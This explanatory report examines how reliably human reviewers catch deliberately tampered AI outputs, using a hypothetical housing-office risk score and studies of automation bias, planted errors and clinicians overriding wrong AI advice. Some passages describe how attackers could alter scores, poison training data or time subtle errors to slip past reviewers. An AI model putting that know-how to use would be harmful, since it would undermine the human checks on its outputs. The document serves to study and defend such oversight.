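# Human override of tampered AI outputs: how often people notice, how often they correct, and what the check is worth

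## What a tampered output is and what a reviewer must do about it

Many organisations let an AI system recommend a decision but leave the decision itself to a person, and rely on that person as a safeguard. The reviewer (whoever sees the output and can accept or reject it) should reject a wrong output and replace it with the right answer before it does harm. Researchers test this safeguard by showing people wrong outputs and counting how many they reject and correct. Many wrong outputs are accidental, but others are wrong because somebody changed them on purpose, which means the reviewer is working against an opponent.

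In a hypothetical city housing office, a model scores each complaint about a rented building from 1 to 20 for the risk of a serious hazard. Buildings that score 15 or above normally get an inspector. A clerk reads the complaint, sees the score and decides whether to send one. For one building the model computes 17, but the clerk's screen shows 4.

Someone working for the landlord may have changed the number before it reached the screen. That would be tampering, a deliberate change to a system's inputs, model, displayed output or explanation, meant to produce a wrong result. Or a bug may have displayed the previous building's score. That would be a malfunction, a fault that makes outputs wrong without anyone intending it. In an ordinary model error, by contrast, the model works as its developers built it but computes 4 for a building that later catches fire, and no log contains a 17.

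The computer security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds the condition that *tampering* must be unauthorized. This excludes the change made by an experimenter who deliberately replaces 17 with 4 to test the clerk. A planted error is a wrong output inserted by an experimenter or auditor who knows the right answer. "Altered output" covers both the landlord's 4 and the experimenter's 4.

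The 4 is wrong because the model computed 17, but the 17 is only a prediction and could also be wrong, since the building may turn out to be safe. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) separate diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle know the true answer, from prognostic tasks, where some uncertainty always remains. A clerk who rejects a false 4 has done the right thing even if the inspector finds nothing.

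All of these look the same on the screen. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs, with no obvious breakdown. An attacker can deliberately make the errors even harder to notice. A bug that shuffles scores between neighbouring files will sooner or later give a 19 to a building with a spotless record, and the clerk will wonder why. The landlord's accomplice can leave such buildings alone, change only files with vague complaints, and pick a 4 because a 1 might draw attention.

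The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes faults from attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, high-risk systems should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and separately should be protected against attacks such as poisoned training data. Engineers can act on that distinction because they can inspect logs and code, which the clerk usually can't do.

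### Where a change can enter

| Place | Example in the housing office | What the clerk could still check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Someone deletes two fire-brigade visits from the record before the model reads it | The fire brigade's own records |
| Model | Someone falsifies old inspection results in the training data, so that the model learns to score one landlord's buildings low | The building's file |
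| Displayed output | A script replaces 17 with 4 between the model and the screen | The building's file, or the model's log |
| Explanation | The screen shows the true 17, but someone has rewritten the reasons beside it as "duplicate entries", so that the clerk dismisses it | The complaint history |

Research on attacks concentrates on the first two rows. NIST (2025) uses "integrity violation" for deliberate interference that makes a predictive system produce the outputs an adversary wants. The adversary may alter the input once the system is running. For example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a vision model misread them. The adversary may also interfere earlier, with the training data or the model's parameters. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that accidental causes also affect outputs through the model, its input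 and its training data.

The swap of 17 for 4 falls outside NIST's catalogue, which leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Microsoft's *Tampering* guidance for software designers gives examples of such attacks, including changing data in a database, in a cache or as it crosses a network. Anyone who sets up a human check should keep these attacks in mind, because a model can pass every robustness test and the reviewer can still see the wrong number.

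The right-hand column matters more to the clerk than the left, because a reviewer catches an altered output by comparing it with something the attacker has not altered. If the accomplice deletes the fire-brigade visits from the only record the clerk can open, the 4 matches the file and even a diligent clerk will approve it.

### From looking to reporting

The European Commission's *Article 14* text says the people who oversee high-risk systems under the AI Act must be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system. For a check to succeed, the clerk must look at the evidence, notice that the 4 does not fit it, decide to override, supply the right answer, and report the fault. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others would have gone well.

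Looking fails when the clerk reads the 4 and never opens the file. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research linking acceptance of wrong advice to consulting less of the information that could expose it. It also cites studies in which some people followed wrong advice even after viewing everything they needed, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". A log of which documents the clerk opened would therefore not prove that the clerk took in their contents.

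A reviewer can also reach the right answer and then give it up. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps, from 90% in the first ten recordings to zero in the last ten. Half of the participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of those first answers showed no significant decline over the experiment. Their final answers were less accurate, and in the last ten recordings 52% were correct, below what the same participants had managed alone. Every AI recommendation in that block was wrong, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer had already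 judged the recording correctly and failed only in the final decision.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes a way to isolate this failure by counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly, then switched to follow wrong advice. The method requires a record of the first judgement, which most workplaces don't keep.

If the clerk rejects the 4, nineteen other numbers remain on the scale. A clerk who chooses 9 has overridden the output without correcting it, and the building still gets no inspector. In the heart-sound task, overriding and correcting are the same, because anyone who rejects "normal" can only choose "abnormal". Other tasks don't measure correction at all. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students enter prescriptions in a simulated system and told them to omit any medicine they believed to be an error. In 36 instances, a student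 replaced a harmful medicine with another one anyway. The instruction is suitable for measuring whether people catch an error, but a high score doesn't show whether the patient would have received the right drug.

A count of reviewers' decisions doesn't show whether they reported a problem. In the all-wrong block of the heart-sound experiment, participants across both groups overrode the AI's wrong recommendations and answered correctly 58% of the time, though guessing would have produced 50%. Yet after the experiment only six of the 48 volunteered that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. A person can evidently override a wrong output without noticing that the system is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe what looks like the same thing in real work, where child-welfare call workers often departed from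 risk scores that a technical glitch had distorted, apparently without detecting the glitch.

Fixing an isolated error without reporting it does little harm. But when the output has been tampered with, the clerk who changes 4 to 17 without telling anyone protects only one building, because the script keeps running.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The bias leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because no advice came (an error of omission).

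The prescribing experiment measured both. Each scenario contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. Without decision support, students missed it in 49% of scenarios. When they had software that normally warned of such problems but failed to warn about this one, they missed it in 78%. The faulty software also raised a false alarm about a safe medicine, and students left that medicine out in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% without software. The researchers had told the students beforehand that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check the alerts against the system's drug reference.

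The 49% is the unaided baseline, which is the error rate for the same kind of reviewer on the same cases without seeing the AI output. Most of the errors in that 78% would have happened without any software, because the students didn't know the pharmacology well enough or didn't look it up. The software's failure to give an alert accounts for the remaining 29 percentage points. For false alarms, by contrast, nearly all of the harm came from the advice.

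A displayed 4 doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the clerk who accepts it both follows wrong advice and fails to act when nothing raises an alarm. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a wrongly low score that leads to inaction as an omission, and a wrongly high score that leads to action as a commission. In those terms, the landlord wants an omission, while a rival who wanted to burden the landlord with inspections would want a commission. A check that works well against one may do little against the other.

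People also reject sound advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this tendency and reported five studies of it. Participants forecast outcomes such as the later success of business students, then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study. But people who had watched it make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. The human forecaster's mistakes were larger on average but did not put people off in the same way.

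Algorithm aversion can do as much damage as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected the identification. Kahn and colleagues also caution that less automation bias doesn't necessarily mean more aversion. Someone with a strong automation bias can't be very averse to algorithms, but someone without the bias may simply be using the advice well.

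This makes any override harder to interpret. A clerk who distrusts the model and ignores every score will reject the landlord's 4, but will also reject hundreds of untampered scores. Participants in the heart-sound experiment did this to a lesser degree. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants who had its help were right only 81% of the time, so they must have rejected some good advice. An evaluation therefore needs to count both the wrong outputs that reviewers reject (the catch rate) and the sound ones they reject (the false alarm rate).

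Attackers can exploit either tendency. The altered explanation in the table makes an untampered score of 17 look like a mistake. If the office discovers the tampering and tells its clerks, Dietvorst's results suggest that some clerks will stop trusting untampered scores.

### Using planted and accidental errors as evidence

Few studies test real reviewers against real attacks. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They filtered by keyword and text similarity before checking papers by hand, so they may have missed some, but only a very large undercount would change the conclusion. Anyone who wants to know how people cope with tampering therefore has to rely on studies of planted errors and malfunctions.

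There is good reason to think such studies carry over, because the clerk responds to what is on the screen and in the file. If a bug and a saboteur produce the same 4 next to the same file, after the same history of good and bad scores, the clerk can't respond to them differently, so the catch rate should be the same for both.

A saboteur has every reason to choose errors that reviewers are likely to miss. Suppose clerks catch 90% of false scores when the complaint is detailed and 20% when it is vague (the numbers are invented). An experimenter who plants errors evenly across both kinds of file will report a catch rate of 55%, but clerks will catch only 20% of the errors from an attacker who picks only vague complaints. The 55% average is accurate for the experiment but overstates how well the office is protected against that attacker.

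Tampering may also affect the evidence surrounding the score. An accidental fault in the score usually leaves the rest of the file intact, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the correct records helped the call workers they studied. An attacker who can get into the database could falsify both the score and the record.

Timing is another difference. Fan and colleagues argue that an attacker can wait until a run of good outputs has made the reviewer less careful. In their model, a reviewer who sees an obvious failure stops relying on the AI for a while, which weakens any attack that follows immediately, so fewer, better-spaced attacks can do more harm than frequent ones. Their evidence comes from simulated reviewers whose trust follows equations the researchers wrote, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in people. Experiments with people do suggest that a good record makes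 reviewers less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Many experiments show people far more errors than a working system would. In the heart-sound study, half of the recommendations were wrong, and a hospital would presumably soon switch off such a system.

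Most of these differences, but not all, suggest that people will catch fewer attacks than planted errors. Schlicker and colleagues point out that their participants, unlike a doctor on a ward, had no patient in front of them and no vital signs to consult. Attackers also vary in skill. One who does not know what the clerk can see may set every score for the landlord's buildings to 1, which is probably easier to spot than a subtle bug.

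## Planting altered outputs and scoring the reviewers

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an organisation can satisfy a checklist for human oversight even if its oversight doesn't work. The housing office, for example, could complete one by confirming that every clerk has heard about automation bias and every screen has an override button. They also describe a test in which reviewers oversee a system for a set period and the organisation counts how many wrong outputs the reviewers detect and override. This test is expensive and requires someone who knows how to run experiments, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. The office would also have to decide whether to repeat it when the model or the staff changes.

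### Running the test

The tester first collects cases with known answers. For an altered score, the answer is the model's original score in the log, 17. The unaltered scores need checking too, because the model makes its own mistakes and a clerk who rejects one deserves credit. The best cases are therefore buildings that inspectors have already visited. When Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) selected test items for people overseeing AI in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, they required answer keys to be at least 90% accurate. Even a key that accurate can distort the results. If it is wrong about 9 of 90 supposedly sound outputs, a reviewer who rejects only those nine has made no mistakes but gets a false alarm rate of 10%.

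The choice of errors can matter more than the choice of reviewers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) modelled the planted errors in *Bias in the Loop* on ones a language model had made when reading emissions tables. Their reviewers caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that broke a reporting rule. A tester could produce almost any average between those numbers by changing the mix, so it is better to report a catch rate for each type of error. The mix should include the errors an attacker would choose, which in the housing office means false scores on vague complaints.

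The altered outputs should also include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught each only a quarter to a third of the time.

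Planting errors more often than they would naturally occur keeps an experiment small, but it probably also makes reviewers more alert than they would be at work. If tampering affects one score in 1,000, a test at the natural rate needs 100,000 decisions to include 100 altered scores. Most experimenters therefore plant far more errors. Four of the seven outputs that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong.

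To find out how much the AI output contributes to the misses, the tester needs the unaided baseline. The tester can use a separate group that works without AI, as in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), or have each reviewer answer before seeing the AI's answer, as half of the participants did in the heart-sound experiment. Asking for a first answer takes fewer people and shows who switched from right to wrong. But this procedure, known as cognitive forcing, may change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. If clerks don't normally record a first answer, I expect a separate group to give the more realistic result.

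Reviewers should know what they would know at work, for instance that the system sometimes errs, but not that someone is testing whether they catch altered outputs. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that tested 17 radiologists before and after they knew that a set of X-rays included fakes. They first rated the images' technical quality without knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of them. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew about the fakes, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average.

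The 41% is a share of radiologists (seven of 17), while the 75% is a share of images, and guessing would have produced 50% (Hall, 2026, *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*). The two figures therefore don't show that the warning nearly doubled detection. The uninformed readers, most of whom reported nothing, are the better guide to what would happen in a hospital on an ordinary day.

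If the clerk in a live office accepts a planted 4, a dangerous building could go uninspected, so someone outside the team must keep a list of the planted scores and restore the true ones before any decision takes effect.

For each output, the tester records what the screen showed, the right answer, the reviewer's decision, any replacement value, any report of a fault and the time taken. A confidence rating takes little effort to add and separates clerks who accepted the 4 with misgivings from those who saw nothing wrong.

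Questions about noticing come at the end, because asking earlier would reveal the test. An open question should come before a direct one. In the heart-sound experiment, the direct question tripled the number of people who reported the AI's decline. Some of the additional people may have noticed it earlier but not thought it worth mentioning, and others may have reported it because the question suggested it. Every participant had worked with the declining AI, so there was no comparison group to show how many people would report a decline that never happened. Classifying free answers also takes judgement. Two of the researchers coded them independently and reached only moderate agreement before settling their differences.

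The debriefing tells reviewers which outputs were altered and what the right answers were. Without it, they may keep distrusting the model, even though the tester planted its worst errors.

### Staged advice, gradual degradation and natural faults

| Design | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged AI advice | Researchers write the outputs themselves and present them as an AI's | Full control over the type, number and position of errors | Reviewers have no working history with the system |
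| Gradual degradation | The outputs get worse as the session goes on | Shows whether people notice that the system is failing | Fatigue and practice also change over the session |
| Natural fault | Researchers find a real malfunction in past records and work out what the system should have shown | Real cases, real consequences and a realistic error rate | No control over the errors, and usually no unaided baseline |

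Beck and colleagues used staged advice, which suits a first test because every reviewer can see the same errors. Researchers can also choose tasks on which a model already fails, so they don't have to write the errors themselves. Shi and colleagues did this by excluding datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or higher.

The heart-sound experiment used gradual degradation. Schlicker and colleagues tested the recordings beforehand to make all four blocks about equally difficult, so that worse performance in the last block wouldn't simply reflect harder recordings. But the blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. They acknowledge that they can't tell which of the two changes produced the results in that block. Gradual decline is also a better model of a malfunction than of sabotage, since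 a script that replaces scores can take full effect immediately.

The child-welfare study by De-Arteaga and colleagues examined a natural fault, so the families were real and nobody had to deceive the call workers. But such studies can only cover faults that somebody eventually discovered, which may not include a skilled attacker's work.

### Catch rates, false alarms and accuracy

Suppose a clerk reviews 100 scores, 10 of them altered, and rejects 6 of the altered scores and 9 of the 90 sound ones.

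| | Altered | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk rejects | 6 | 9 |
| Clerk accepts | 4 | 81 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

- Catch rate = altered outputs rejected ÷ all altered outputs = 6/10 = 60%
- Undercorrection = altered outputs accepted ÷ all altered outputs = 4/10 = 40%
- False alarm rate, or overcorrection = sound outputs rejected ÷ all sound outputs = 9/90 = 10%

The terms undercorrection and overcorrection come from Beck and colleagues. Despite the names, neither measures whether the reviewer supplied the right replacement. If the clerk changed only four of the six rejected scores to the right number, he or she corrected four of the ten altered outputs, or 40%.

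A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence in the ten papers would have caught all 100 errors.

Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The clerk handled 87 of the 100 scores properly, but a clerk who accepted everything without reading would have handled 90 properly. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting human accuracy in two:

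- q₀ = the probability that the human is right, given that the AI is wrong
- q₁ = the probability that the human is right, given that the AI is right

In a task with two possible answers, q₀ equals the catch rate and q₁ equals one minus the false alarm rate. On the 20-point scale, q₀ can be lower than the catch rate because not every override is a correction. If a share w of the outputs is wrong, overall accuracy is w × q₀ + (1 − w) × q₁. With 10% of outputs wrong, a gain of 5 percentage points in q₁ offsets a loss of 45 points in q₀. Shi and colleagues found that one form of AI assistance raised overall human accuracy while lowering q₀.

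Ten altered scores are too few to estimate one clerk's rate precisely. The 95% Wilson score interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 31% to 83%. For 60 out of 100, it would run from about 50% to 69%. Both calculations treat the decisions as independent. Ten decisions from each of ten clerks are not quite independent, because some clerks are better than others, and the analysis has to allow for those differences.

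### Sensitivity and response bias

A clerk can raise the catch rate by rejecting more scores. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates this willingness to reject from the ability to tell altered scores from sound ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI, with an error in the output as the signal. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is the person's tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. They extend the approach to unfair outputs, for which the tester must first choose a standard of fairness.

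In the simplest version of the theory, each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, represented as a position on a line. The impressions from sound outputs form a bell curve on that line. Those from altered outputs form another of the same width, further towards "wrong", and the two curves overlap. The reviewer rejects every output beyond some threshold. The sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response bias, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold.

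Benk and Miller give the formulas, in which H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate, and Z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve:

- d' = Z(H) − Z(F)
- c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For the clerk in the example, Z(0.60) is about 0.25 and Z(0.10) is about −1.28, which gives a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.5. A d' of zero would mean the clerk rejects altered and sound scores equally often. A positive c means the clerk leans towards accepting scores.

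Now take a colleague who catches 90% of altered scores but also rejects 40% of the sound ones. The colleague's d' is also about 1.5, so the two clerks are equally good at telling altered scores from sound ones. The colleague's c is about −0.5, which reflects a greater willingness to reject. If the office wants more catches and can tolerate more false alarms, it could ask the first clerk to be more suspicious. To get more catches without more false alarms, it has to raise d', for example by giving clerks better evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats the monitoring of AI as signal detection, points out that people can detect the relevant cues only if they are accessible, observable and timely. If an attacker has altered those cues too, d' may be close to zero.

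In Benk and Miller's own experiment, AI advice shifted people's threshold for saying yes, a change that accuracy scores didn't reveal. They asked 290 people whether a set of words contained a given theme, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower for people who received recommendations than for people without AI, meaning that they needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but had no effect on c. The experiment doesn't give a catch rate, because a "hit" was finding a theme, not catching an AI error.

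The formulas can fail when few errors are planted. A clerk who catches all ten has a catch rate of 100%, for which Z is infinite. A common fix is to replace a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases used to calculate the rate, so ten out of ten counts as 95%.

### What happens when altered outputs are rare

If one score in 1,000 is altered, 10,000 scores will include 10 altered ones. At the rates in the example, the clerk rejects 6 of them, along with 999 of the 9,990 unaltered scores. Only 6 of the 1,005 rejections, or 0.6%, are of altered scores, compared with 6 of 15, or 40%, in the test. An IT department that investigated every rejection would probably give up long before it found the script.

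Even this calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the clerk still catches 60%. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with a standardised difference in response criterion (c) of 1.80 (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell whether a target was present (d') did not change reliably. The shift in c was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices. Smaller studies tended to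 report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true average could be lower.

A shift in c alone can do a lot of damage. If the clerk's d' stayed at 1.5 but c rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the catch rate would fall from 60% to about 41%, and the false alarm rate from 10% to about 4%. (The size of this shift is invented.)

In most of this research, people look for weapons, tumours or letters rather than AI errors. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* is a closer case. Its participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with AI predictions to help them. They had little or no bias when matches and mismatches were equally common, but leaned considerably towards "match" when mismatches were rare.

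Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift away from reporting rare things when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Without such feedback, people sometimes report rare things more readily, as *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes. Office clerks rarely find out which scores were false, so the effect may be weaker for them than in many laboratories. Boredom could still make them miss false scores. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, which is a reason to run a test for as long as a normal work shift.

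Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students appeared to miss even more. This happens because voting lowers the detection rate when each reviewer misses most errors. If each of three independent reviewers catches an error with probability p, the majority catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. Three clerks who each catch 40% of altered scores would catch 35% by majority vote.

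Planting errors can change how people work. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on a commercial image-labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Users also labelled test images, on which they received feedback. When the researchers raised the share of test images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. An office that plants many errors and gives feedback on them may therefore be measuring clerks who are more suspicious than they normally are.

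It could also keep planting errors permanently for that reason. Airports do something similar. Many countries require a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one of their experiments, people searched for two rare letters, and adding extra displays with known targets and feedback raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, all the extra displays contained the same letter, and detection of the other letter did not improve. Similarly, clerks who practise on planted 4s may get no better at spotting a rewritten explanation.

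## How often clinicians override wrong AI recommendations

In experiments, clinicians rejected anywhere from about 10% to about 86% of wrong AI recommendations. Both figures come from doctors judging skin lesions, so the type of task can't explain the spread. An average would be of little use to anyone setting up a check, because the experimenters counted different things and tested people with very different knowledge of the task.

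### An AI that got steadily worse

In the last block of the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants overrode 58% of the AI's recommendations. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants' accuracy was also their override rate.

The researchers gave participants reason to trust the AI by telling them that it had been right 96% of the time in validation and was more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a problem. But the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that nine of ten were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. Seven of the ten wrong recommendations in the first three blocks were false alarms, the type of error participants had been told was more likely. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% over the four blocks.

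The 24 participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation provide an unaided baseline. This baseline stayed level while the AI deteriorated, so lack of skill doesn't explain the fall. In the last three blocks, people with AI advice did worse than the baseline.

The first answers also help with two weaknesses of the design. The blocks came in a fixed order, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores, and the last block had mismatched pictures. Participants gave their first answers under the same conditions, so neither tiredness nor the mismatch is likely to have caused the whole fall, although a group of 24 is too small to rule out a modest effect. The mismatch may still have changed how people treated the advice, either by warning them that something was wrong or by making them less sure of themselves.

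Some participants resisted the wrong advice much better than others. If everyone had had the same 58% chance of getting each of the ten recordings right, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The actual figure was 25. Seniority would not have identified the better ones, because work experience made no difference to the results. (The sample consisted of 18 final-year students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors.)

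In the last block, participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected this cognitive forcing to help. Someone who has already listened to a recording and reached a view should be able to treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence, whereas someone who sees that answer first may listen for sounds that confirm it. The two groups' scores followed significantly different courses over the four blocks, but this isn't strong evidence that cognitive forcing does harm. Individual scores varied so widely that the 95% interval for the difference in the last block runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points.

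Cognitive forcing also did not help people notice that the AI was failing, even though participants who answered first saw every disagreement between their own answer and the AI's. Six participants (12.5%), three from each group, volunteered that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said so, including ten who had seen the AI's answer first and eight who had answered first.

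Participants' ratings during the task suggest a reason. Their confidence in their own first answers had dropped significantly by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. As the AI got worse, they apparently began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI, though their first answers were about as accurate as before. Even in the block where the AI was always wrong, average trust was 3.03 on a five-point scale where 3 meant "neutral". Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to blame themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

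They also propose two definitions of successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks, they did worse than people working without the AI.

### Wrong suggestions in breast imaging and brain scans

An earlier experiment found much lower rates. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to rely on it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

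| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows corrections, not overrides. A radiologist who rejected the AI's wrong category but chose another wrong one still counts as wrong, so the override rates must have been at least as high as these figures, and possibly much higher.

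The gap between the columns also overstates the damage done by wrong advice. Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every image, so there was no unaided baseline. Correct suggestions presumably helped radiologists who would otherwise have chosen the wrong category, making the left-hand column higher than it would have been without AI.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more recent mammography experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists reviewed 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When they saw the AI's recommendation first, the radiologists followed the altered ones in 65 of 180 cases (36%), which implies an override rate of about 64%.

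When the radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's recommendation, they wrongly changed a correct first reading in 61 of 180 cases (34%). Again, committing to an answer first offered little protection. When the AI's recommendation came first, the two least experienced readers followed it in about 42% of cases and the two most experienced in 30%, but with only two people at each level, the difference could easily reflect individual habits.

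Training made a much clearer difference in an experiment by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026). They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 fictional breast cases, each with the AI's estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a badly wrong one, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

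Residents early in their training recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77% of cases when given sound estimates and 45% when given wrong ones. In cases that described a cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, were right in 91% of cases with sound estimates and 89% with wrong ones.

On a five-point scale, junior residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when the estimate was correct and 3 when it was wrong. Among advanced residents, it fell from 5 to 1. The junior residents seem to have sensed that some estimates were doubtful without knowing what to do instead.

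Pesapane's radiologists also read every examination without AI, but AuntMinnieEurope gives their unaided accuracy only for the cases with unaltered recommendations. The other two studies had no unaided condition. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares aided and unaided readings of misleading cases. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans, with and without an AI that marked suspicious places. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the marking. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

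Without AI, the novices did as well on these scans as the experts. The experts did better only when the AI was wrong. An organisation that selects reviewers by testing them without AI might therefore learn little about who can resist bad advice. The result needs repeating, though, because each group had only 30 readings.

### Advice from language models

A language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis, unlike a tool that only outputs a category or marks a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial of language model advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had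 inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the originals. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The course evidently didn't fully protect them. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

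The 76.1% covers all six cases, including the three with unaltered advice. If physicians did as well on those three as the comparison group did overall, they were right in about 62% of the altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some were probably right because they never saw the wrong advice, and the rate among those who read it was probably below 62%.

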